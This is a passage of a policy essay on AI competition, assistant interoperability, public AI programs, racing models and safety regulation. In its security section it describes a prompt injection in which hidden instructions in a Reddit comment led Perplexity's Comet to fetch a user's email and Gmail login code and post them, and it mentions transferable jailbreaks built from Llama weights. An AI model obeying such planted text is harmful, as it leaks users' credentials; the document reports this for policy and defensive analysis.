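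In March 2026 a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access and barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site while the case continued, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban, reasoning that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

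Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on September 10. The case is now back in the trial court, where Amazon has filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

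The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) ties it to the facts of the case, in which Comet ran on the user's own computer. An agent that visited Amazon from its developer's data center might lose. The court also decided only that Amazon probably can't use the hacking law against Perplexity, and did not order Amazon to let agents in. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store, three months after the Commission ordered Meta to stop shutting others out of WhatsApp. Amazon is also inconsistent, since in 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, a feature that places orders on other companies' websites.

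### Changing assistants and buying a kettle

Suppose a woman in Milan switches from Gemini to Claude on her Android phone and asks it to buy a kettle on Amazon. A company can stop her at six points:

1. Google has to hand over her Gemini conversations. The GDPR leaves it little room to refuse, though it can probably leave out inferences.
2. Anthropic has to accept them. The GDPR does not oblige a new provider to import anything.
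3. Google has to let her start Claude by voice and let Claude operate other apps. It can refuse until August 2027, and after that it can refuse control of other apps if Claude fails a security certification.
4. Amazon's app has to offer outside assistants a way to place orders. The Android decision covers only the tasks that an app chooses to make available this way, so Claude may have to tap through Amazon's screens as a person would.
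5. Amazon has to tolerate that. It may detect the agent and block it, or close her account.
6. Her bank has to approve the payment, and an automated purchase can look like fraud.

If each step independently worked 90 percent of the time, she would get her kettle only about 53 percent of the time. Rules that remove one barrier at a time can therefore leave users little better off until the last barrier is gone.

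Her location also matters, because in Milan the Android decision applies to her but the Ninth Circuit's ruling does not, while the reverse is true for a user in San Francisco.

### Security as a reason and as a pretext

An assistant that can read a screen and press buttons can do serious damage if someone manipulates it. Models take in instructions and ordinary text through the same channel, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page, an email or a product review that the agent may obey, which is called prompt injection. In August 2025, researchers at Brave tested Comet, a Perplexity browser that competes with Brave's own, by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, it looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from Gmail and posted both in a reply. Perplexity patched the flaw, but agents from other companies are vulnerable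 to the same kind of attack.

Privacy is at risk even without an attacker. A screenshot of an Amazon page can include a home address and past orders. A user who taps a consent button on a phone may also be sharing other people's data. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that brings up a flight number when the user's partner asks about it in a message. The assistant has to read the partner's message to do that, and the partner may never have agreed to share it with the assistant's developer.

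Google warns that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass security safeguards built into the phone (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The warning is reasonable, although Gemini already has these permissions and can be manipulated too.

Three precautions reduce the danger without closing the interface. Accreditation means that someone checks a developer's security before its agent gets access. It keeps out careless firms, but it cannot stop an accredited agent from reading a malicious page. Limited permissions help with that. If an agent may spend no more than €50, at one shop, within the next hour, a hidden command to buy a €900 phone will fail. The shop can also ask the user to confirm before paying. Logging records which agent did what, so that a retailer can trace a bad order and cut off one faulty agent instead of all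 of them. (The logs are also a new store of sensitive data, so someone has to protect them.)

Logging works only if agents identify themselves. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser, and Perplexity had a reason not to label its agent, since labeled agents are easier to block. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore favor Amazon unless it also stopped Amazon from blocking them without a good reason.

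Outsiders can look for three signs that a firm's stated reason for blocking a rival is a pretext. The firm may hold the rival to a standard that its own product doesn't have to meet, or impose a complete ban where a spending limit or a confirmation screen would do. The stated danger may also disappear once the rival pays, although Meta could fairly say that fees would have paid for more servers. A company can also have both a real concern and a commercial motive. Comet had a serious security flaw, and a shopping agent that goes straight to the cheapest product also bypasses Amazon's advertisements.

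The Commission tried to allow for both in the Android decision. For five of the most sensitive features, including control of other apps, Google may refuse assistants that don't meet privacy and security standards. The standards must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial conditions. Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. A critique on a legal blog, Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, argues that the Commission still gave back some of the control it had taken from Google. Whether it did depends largely on what the standards require, and Google drafts them. Google must publish the draft by February 1, 2027, so that competitors and the Commission can comment before the first applications open in May.

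## Could public AI reduce dependence on large firms?

A rule that opens Android to Claude or WhatsApp to ChatGPT gives people more choice, but only among companies. Public AI would add public bodies as suppliers. They would own or control computing power, models or services and offer them on public-interest terms. Narechania and Sitaraman want a public cloud as well as rules for private ones.

Public computing power is a cluster of chips that people can use without renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It makes anyone who needs to train or test a model less dependent on the cloud companies, but not less dependent on Nvidia, because public clusters need chips too.

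A publicly built model limits the power of developers such as OpenAI. A company can switch to the public model if its supplier cuts it off, as Anthropic did to Windsurf, provided the model is good enough for the job and the company can run it on its own machines.

A public service runs a model for people who don't have the hardware to run one themselves, and it can keep their data away from technology companies. It can also use someone else's open-weight model, which makes it the cheapest kind of public AI to start. But its operator then depends on Meta or a Chinese lab to keep releasing new models.

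### The case for a public option

Supporters expect a public option to show what AI ought to cost. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month for ChatGPT, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The university cannot easily tell whether that price is fair. If it ran its own assistant for $4, it could use that figure to ask OpenAI for a discount, even if most students kept using ChatGPT. If the public assistant were much worse, though, OpenAI could reasonably say that the two prices were for different products.

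Supporters also want to help those who cannot afford private computing power. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) lists researchers, start-ups and public institutions as the main beneficiaries of CalCompute, the public cloud that California's frontier safety law is meant to start.

A public cluster could also give regulators expertise from outside the labs, which California is short of. To carry out its part of SB 53, the state's technology department asked for one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, according to the California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2026) for an April budget hearing. Engineers who had run large models on a public cluster could tell the state whether a lab's explanation of an incident was plausible, though the labs would probably try to hire the best of them.

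### What governments have built so far

| Program | Public money | Capacity | Users | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute (California) | None by May 2026 | None | None | Plan due January 1, 2027 |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $35 million over five years for an operations center | About 5,000 H100 chips in the pilot | Over 800 research projects | Becoming permanent |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Over 10 million chip-hours, plus university funds | Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | A cantonal government, a newsroom, medical researchers | Version 1.5 released in July 2026 |
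| AI factories (EU) | €7 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputing | 15 sites planned by 2026 | Researchers and companies that apply | Taking applications |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Over €10 billion planned | Up to seven sites | None | Bidding opened in July 2026 |

CalCompute exists only in California statute. The law creates a 14-member consortium, with three seats for labor organizations and three for public-interest groups, to plan a computing cluster, preferably one owned by the University of California. But that part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. State officials expected the planning to cost $2.5 million, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and nobody had a figure for running the cluster. The legislature had provided no money by May 2026, according to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project.

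StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported on December 1 that a consortium was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources. The consortium may not be the official body, because a campaign group that is not a government agency also calls itself CalCompute and set out to write the report that the law requires. In mid-2026 the group was trying to raise about $14,000 for the work, including $10,000 to rent computing power.

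The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is much further along. Since January 2024 it has given American researchers access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that the government is making the program permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 800 projects and over 25 private partners. In September it announced an operations center led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The center's $35 million award (Bruch, 2026) pays more for coordination, a website and training than for chips. California Compute puts the pilot's capacity at about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would be about six chips per project if they were shared equally, though the projects did not all run at once.

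Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained a model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and first released it in September 2025. Unlike most developers of open-weight models, they publish its training data and code as well as its weights. Swisscom (2025) reports that CSCS contributed over 10 million hours of chip time to Apertus and related models. CSCS (2026), which announces version 1.5, reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, and that Bajour, a Basel news site, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a separate public service through which anyone can chat with Apertus. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models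 from private companies."

The European Union has spent the most. Its AI factories are built around public supercomputers, and researchers can use them for free. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, and another of the same class is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU also plans much larger gigafactories. It and its member states hope to provide over €10 billion for them and attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that firm commitments came to only about €1 billion when bidding opened.

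### How small is that?

Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for the use of about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Latent Space's *Google will pay SpaceX $920M per month for compute*. That is $11 billion a year, more than the NSF's annual budget of about $9 billion. The total over 33 months is $30 billion, roughly what Europe hopes to raise for all seven gigafactories.

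This is only one contract with an outside supplier, and Google mostly builds its own data centers. Its parent, Alphabet, spent about $90 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on servers and data centers.

Google's rented chips outnumber the NAIRR pilot's by 22 to one, and many are probably newer. A training run at California's frontier threshold would take 70 million chip-hours. Even if the pilot had stopped all its other work, it would have needed 19 months to finish the run, and the model would have been out of date by then.

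### Who gets the money?

Public programs buy much of what they need from the companies they are meant to be an alternative to. Stan points out that the gigafactories' chips will still be American. If half of the planned €30 billion were spent on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would make about €11 billion at its 75 percent margin, slightly more than the public contribution to the whole project.

In 2021 the AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society objected that the government would probably license much of the planned NAIRR from the large technology companies, so a project meant to open up AI would strengthen them. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft have since become partners. A graduate student who learns to work on Microsoft's cloud at public expense may well keep using it in her first job.

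Supporters have two replies, which suit different programs. The first is the NSF's argument that private partners enabled research and teaching that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. This is plausible, since the companies can offer far more computing power than the NSF could buy. But it does not answer the complaint about dependence, because a company that supplies a program voluntarily can stop doing so.

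In California, supporters reply that the state should own its cluster. The law requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own expert staff, and the consortium must disclose any proposed partnership with a technology company. Ownership is a better answer to AI Now's objection because the state would pay Nvidia once for a chip, whereas renting one from Amazon means paying for as long as the project lasts and accepting Amazon's terms. CalCompute would still not be fully independent. The University of California could accept private donations to build it, and this part of the law does not specify who may give. State officials also expected contractors to do most of the planning because the deadline was short.

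The subsidy to Nvidia may matter less than it appears. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, so a European purchase mostly takes chips from another customer and adds little to Nvidia's profits. Cloud credits are a more serious concern because they cost a cloud company little if it has spare capacity and may win it customers for years.

Apertus comes closest to independence. Public employees built it on a public supercomputer, and its license lets anyone use or change it, so no company can withdraw it. But the supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, so the project still depends on a large firm.

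### Would a public model have to pass the same tests?

The EU AI Act would generally apply to public AI developers, since it covers public authorities, though it exempts models built solely for scientific research. It is doubtful whether California's SB 53 covers a state university, because the law applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model and its sponsors had companies in mind.

No public model is close to testing this. If the Swiss had put all 10 million chip-hours into one training run, that run would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, just over Europe's threshold for systemic risk and about a seventh of California's. Some of the hours went into other models, so the first version of Apertus was probably below both thresholds. The main reason to think Apertus is safe is that more dangerous models are already available.

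A government that built a frontier model would have no shareholders pressing for an early release, though generals or ministers might press for one. If the government published the weights, the model would be as hard to recall as Meta's open-weight models. Publishing the training data would let evaluators check, for example, whether the model had learned from papers on dangerous viruses, but it would give the same information to anyone who wanted to build a version with fewer safeguards.

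The government would also be regulating itself. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics came to think it was too lenient with the industry it was promoting. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator. Public AI would need a similar division from the start, so that the agency testing a model did not answer to the people who built it.

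### Computing power for safety research

Public computing is much better suited to safety research than to frontier training. If testing an open-weight model for dangerous abilities took 64 chips for two weeks, a cluster the size of the NAIRR pilot could run about 2,000 such tests a year. Researchers could also use it to check a lab's published results, or to study how easily someone can train the safeguards out of an open model.

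This was part of California's plan from the beginning. The bill SB 1047 (California Legislature, 2024) made the safe deployment of large models part of CalCompute's "primary focus," together with fair access to innovation. SB 53 has a broader list of aims, but the Senate's analysis still mentions safety testing. Safety groups and labor unions both supported SB 53, and both would benefit from a cluster that a union-backed researcher could use to study hiring software and a safety researcher could use to study bioweapons risk.

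Even with 5,000 H100s, a researcher cannot look inside a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI agrees or a law requires it. But public computing does give evaluators resources that the labs do not pay for, which partly answers Karpf's worry that they will come to depend on the industry's money.

A public cluster could also be misused. Someone could get access by proposing to study medical chatbots, then use the chips to remove the safeguards from an open model. The volunteers working on CalCompute list how to vet users and projects among the questions they have to answer. Commercial clouds have the same problem, but misuse would be more embarrassing for a public agency.

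### What a realistic budget can buy

California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of what companies charge. The request comes to roughly $10 for each of their about two million students, compared with $120 a year for a ChatGPT license at the University of California's old minimum price. The colleges may be underestimating the cost of running the network, but many students would use it only occasionally, and open-weight models are now good enough for most coursework.

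Services like this are probably the best use of a modest budget. They can limit what companies charge for routine work such as translation, tutoring and searching documents, and they keep sensitive records under public control. But companies already compete hard for this work, so the savings may be smaller than supporters hope. A few hundred million dollars would achieve more in research, where it could pay for a cluster several times the size of the NAIRR pilot's.

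None of this would do much to limit the power of OpenAI or Anthropic over customers who need the newest models, and it would barely affect Nvidia. A public developer at the frontier would need billions of dollars a year for computing alone, and no legislature has come close to providing that. On November 19, 2026, the University of California announced another deal to give its students ChatGPT, though its staff were still considering an in-house alternative.

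## Would more competition make AI more dangerous?

Critics propose separation, neutrality, open interfaces and public AI largely to give the biggest AI companies more competition. Many safety advocates object that more competition would make AI more dangerous, and critics who take catastrophic risk seriously need to answer that objection. A lab that expects to lose customers to whoever releases the next model first has a reason to test less, and each new rival adds to the pressure.

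### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument as a simple game in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

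A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams compete, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. If both choose s = 0.8, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of winning safely. A team that cuts its safety to 0.7 raises its chance of winning to 59.5 percent and its chance of winning safely to about 42 percent, so it benefits from the cut. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where another cut of 0.1 would lower a team's chance of winning safely from 25 percent to 24. Both teams end up worse off, because the risk of disaster has risen from 20 percent to 50 and each team's chance of winning safely has fallen from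 40 percent to 25.

When nobody knows any team's skill, each team chooses

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. With µ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
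|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams' knowledge of their own and each other's skill increases the danger, because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is skilled enough to be cautious. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, which is roughly the opposite of antimonopoly policy.

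Their game models a single race for one prize and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that drug companies also gain from being early, but don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make carelessness expensive. These pressures are weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on other people.

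Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, treated safety as a problem of trust. For example, suppose that caution is worth 10 to a lab if its rival is also cautious and 0 if the rival rushes. Rushing is worth 8 against a cautious rival and 4 if both rush. If p is the probability that the rival is cautious, the lab should be cautious when

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p),

which means when p is above two-thirds. A fine that costs any lab 2 for rushing lowers the required trust to one-third, without removing a competitor.

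### Newer models of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. With enough competitors, firms race even when they expect the outcome to be bad for them, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Bueno de Mesquita notes that such firms may want industry-wide rules because the rules would relieve the pressure on all of them. A lab could therefore have a self-interested reason to request regulation other than keeping out rivals.

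Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on the race. In the main scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took these figures from a forecasting group's worked example, so they are assumptions. The useful part is how the risk changes with the conditions:

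| Scenario | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race, but a head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule slows all three by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three labs slowed almost to a halt, the risk would fall only to 57 percent. In this model, having one fewer competitor reduces the risk considerably, but making a head start less valuable reduces it slightly more. A head start is worth less when customers can easily move to a later model, so portability could make the race safer. It could also make the race more dangerous, since a lab that fell a month behind might lose its customers immediately. Gan's model does not show which effect is larger.

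*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting firms watch each other and respond. In its model, two firms advance their capabilities while safety research improves at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer in both firms' interest. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

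Knowledge of rivals increases the danger in the 2013 game but reduces it here, because teams in the older game choose once and cannot react. Real labs release models every few months and constantly adjust to each other, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

### What labs have done under pressure

The evidence from AI companies consists mostly of changed promises. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months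 for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient, which may be true, but automated tests mainly find dangers someone has already thought of.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it retreated from unilateral pauses. Its original safety policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic repeats its argument against pausing alone but admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," so it weakened its promise because of competition it expected.

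Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that Washington had lost interest in safety rules. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might also be impossible for one company to achieve. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought that blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but wasn't wrong.

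Competition can also lead companies to adopt each other's precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. The claim that Anthropic influenced these decisions comes from Anthropic itself, but the timing is consistent with it.

None of this shows that any model became more dangerous because its developer had more rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that labs risk losing market share if they delay a release for testing, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

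### Would a monopolist be safer?

Antimonopoly critics can reply that concentration has not prevented an AI race. A handful of companies are competing, mostly with money from the largest technology firms. Even two competitors can be enough to create a race, as when Boeing hurried the 737 MAX into service to keep up with Airbus.

A monopolist would not necessarily be careful either. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company with no active rival keeps developing its technology until the growth in its profits no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month's work would raise all future profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the company goes ahead, because it counts only its own losses. Two competitors always go at least as far as the monopolist, but in several of the paper's examples they cannot go much further, provided each can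 immediately see when the other stops.

Vipra and Korinek found that market concentration could make AI either safer or more dangerous. A responsible monopolist could take its time, and regulators would have fewer companies to watch. But monopoly profits could also pay for larger training runs and more lobbying against safety rules. They wanted the leading developers to face strict standards, much as electricity companies do, while new firms remained free to compete with them.

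They also worried that a single model's errors would spread through every industry that used it. Suppose each AI supplier has a 2 percent chance of a disabling flaw each year. If one supplier serves the whole economy, everything fails at once about every 50 years. If two suppliers each serve half, and their flaws are unrelated, the average damage is the same. Some failure is about twice as likely each year, but both suppliers fail in the same year only about once in 2,500 years.

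In practice, different companies' models share weaknesses. In 2023, researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to design attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A second supplier therefore gives less protection than the calculation suggests, and a company that publishes its model's weights can weaken its competitors' safeguards.

A dominant supplier might also become too important to punish. If most hospitals and banks depended on one model, a regulator that took it offline could do more damage than the flaw that prompted the shutdown. The supplier would know this. The regulator's threat to shut the model down would be more believable if a good substitute were available.

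Competitors also have a reason to find each other's failures. For example, researchers at Brave, a competitor of Perplexity, found the security flaw in Perplexity's browser when they tested it. Independent testers can do this too, but they usually have less money, and a monopolist could more easily shut them out.

### Competition and safety in other industries

Research on other industries suggests that the effect of competition on safety depends heavily on what customers can see. In the 1990s, English hospitals could compete on price for contracts from the National Health Service. The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues found that heart-attack patients were more likely to die where competition was stronger. After 2006, the government fixed prices and let patients choose among hospitals. Propper and other economists found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

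AI today looks more like the earlier hospital market. A business can easily compare two models' prices and abilities, but it cannot tell which one is more likely to help someone make a biological weapon. Even if it could, it would have little reason to choose the safer model, because most of the harm would fall on others. Better information would help more with ordinary product safety, such as a medical chatbot's error rate, than with catastrophic risk.

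Competition can also corrupt inspectors. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found in 2013 that garages with more local competitors were more lenient. Customers who wanted to pass could go elsewhere. This supports Charlie Bullock's warning about competing AI evaluators. Critics can want more competition among AI labs without wanting it among auditors.

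Some competitors do cooperate on safety. American nuclear power companies inspect each other's plants and share good practices through an industry institute. Askell and colleagues note that the institute has a better reputation than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, possibly because the federal nuclear regulator can punish companies that ignore the institute.

### Which competition is dangerous?

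The racing models describe companies trying to build the most capable AI first. A start-up that sells a legal assistant built on Claude is not in that race. It may sell a careless product and harm its clients, but a second legal assistant doesn't require anyone to train a more dangerous model. Most antimonopoly measures concern this kind of competition, or competition in cloud computing and distribution:

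| Measure | Likely effect on the frontier race |
|---|---|
| Neutrality duty for model developers | Small. It protects application companies and may make winning less profitable |
| Opening Android and WhatsApp to rival assistants | Small at first, though a new lab could reach customers more easily |
| Portability of chat history and data | Uncertain. A lead is less lasting, but customers leave a slower lab sooner |
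| Separating cloud companies from model developers | Uncertain. Labs lose a source of money, but challengers get fairer access to chips |
| Public AI for research and routine services | Very small |
| Subsidizing new frontier labs, or splitting an existing one | Probably faster and riskier |

Separation is the hardest to judge. If Google had to sell its cloud business, it would still develop Gemini, so the number of frontier labs would not change. Google would have less cloud revenue to spend on training, and Anthropic and OpenAI might lose investors. But a neutral cloud company would also rent chips to developers just behind the leaders, and Askell and her co-authors expected a race to be worse when the front-runners are close together. A critic who wants separation for other reasons should at least consider who would get the extra computing power.

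The layers also affect each other, because labs pay for training partly with what they earn from applications, especially programming tools. If competition reduced those earnings, labs might train fewer large models, or hurry to build a better one to recover their margins.

A public frontier lab would add a competitor, but Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think it could make the race safer if it put safety first, because private labs would then have less reason to rush. That depends on the government's motives, since a public lab built to beat China would be racing too.

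The most radical way to weaken private control of frontier research would be for every lab to publish its findings immediately. In Gan's model, this removes the reason to race because no lab can get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. In practice, publications are late and incomplete, and foreign developers can read them too. The model also covers only the risk of AI escaping its developers' control, not the risk of people using the published research to do harm.

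## Can one law serve both safety and competition?

The racing models are a reason to be careful about creating new frontier labs, but they don't justify making a small lab spend a larger share of its money on safety paperwork than Google does, or letting a cloud company turn away a rival by calling it unsafe. A safety law could prevent both, and lawmakers have at least five ways to write such a law.

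| Design | What it would stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise with size | Fixed costs that only large firms can spread | A small developer with a dangerous model may get too little scrutiny |
| Publicly funded tests for small developers | Testing bills that keep newcomers out | Public money, and queues |
| Competition review of each safety standard | Standards that copy one company's practice | Delay and lawsuits |
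| Safety approval that depends on fair access | A licensed firm shutting out rivals | A safety agency with two jobs |
| Separation alongside safety supervision | A cloud company favoring its own model | More challengers near the frontier |

Existing laws mostly impose their duties all at once, when a company passes a threshold of revenue or computing power. A sliding scale would start with a short report and add a safety framework, permanent staff and outside reviews as the company grew. But a company with 30 employees can build a dangerous model, so it makes sense to scale the paperwork to revenue and base the testing on what the model can do. California may take a different approach. In November 2026, state officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*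 (2026), which does not mention lighter duties for small ones.

Moving safety duties to the businesses that adapt a model does not solve the problem. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) show that a badly designed minimum safety standard can lower overall safety, because the original developer leaves the work to its customers. Suppose a developer spends $6 million on safety and a start-up using its model spends $1 million. If a rule makes the start-up spend $3 million and the developer cuts back to $2 million, total spending falls from $7 million to $5 million, and the smaller company pays more.

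Public funding would let a small developer take the full test without paying for it, whereas Congress let small toymakers skip some tests. But if public testers could handle only 20 models a year and 40 small developers applied, some would have to wait while large firms hired private testers and launched.

In a competition review, the antitrust agency would read each draft standard and publish an opinion on who could comply and whether another method would protect the public equally well. Since 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission has had to consider how its own rules affect competition, and business groups have sued over whether it did so adequately. A review of an AI standard could check whether it merely matched the existing tests of the companies that helped write it, which the AI Now Institute worries could happen at the government safety institutes.

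Nuclear power offers a precedent for tying safety approval to fair access. From 1970 to 2005, an American utility that wanted to build a commercial reactor needed an antitrust review as well as a safety review. In one case, the regulator made Alabama Power offer a rural electric cooperative part ownership of its Farley plant, but the plant had been running for years by the time the case ended. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended, so lawmakers would do better to attach access duties to the company than to each model.

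Banking combines separation with supervision: American law limits common ownership of banks and commercial companies, and examiners check whether each bank could survive heavy losses. In AI, separating cloud companies from model developers could even help with safety. An independent cloud company could report a customer's suspicious training run, while Google, which trains models on its own cloud, would have to report itself. But separation could also make the race between developers closer.

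### Licensed private regulators

All five designs need a government agency that knows how to test AI. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can keep up with the technology on their own, and propose licensing private regulators. The government would choose the result it wanted and license several organizations whose methods achieved it. Every developer would have to hire one of them, and could switch to another. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, also advised on California's November recommendations, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic.

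One of their examples is a rule to stop frontier models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. An expert panel would license testing companies that could give "high confidence" that a model would resist the best known attacks. The panel would also keep checking the companies' work. This could help competition, because a newcomer could choose the cheapest approved method, and no single lab's method would become compulsory.

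The obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since any that missed the government's target would risk losing its license. This is more convincing for self-driving cars, another of their examples, than for biological attacks. Officials can count car accidents, but they can't wait for biological attacks to happen, so they would have to judge the quality of the tests. That takes much of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply.

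Hadfield and Clark acknowledge most of these problems. They accept that governments would still need technical staff, and they cite the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes. They also concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. Even six might not be enough, because if three private regulators had two clients each, a regulator that failed one client could lose half its revenue. Hadfield and Clark suggest making it cheaper to switch regulators, but that would also make it easier to shop for a lenient one.

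Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modeled how a government should reward private regulators. In their model, good detection costs more than poor detection, and developers can see which kind they face. A bounty for each unsafe developer caught fails because developers behave well under a good regulator, so that regulator earns no bounties and stops paying for detection. Bova and colleagues would instead pay every regulator except those that missed something they should have caught.

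A simplified version shows what this demands of the government. Suppose good detection costs 1 unit, the payment is g, and the government discovers a fraction q of what poor regulators miss. A good regulator earns g − 1 and a poor one earns (1 − q)g, so good work pays when

qg > 1.

The payment has to be above 2 if the government finds half of the failures, and above 10 if it finds a tenth. Private regulators can therefore add to a competent public regulator but cannot replace it.

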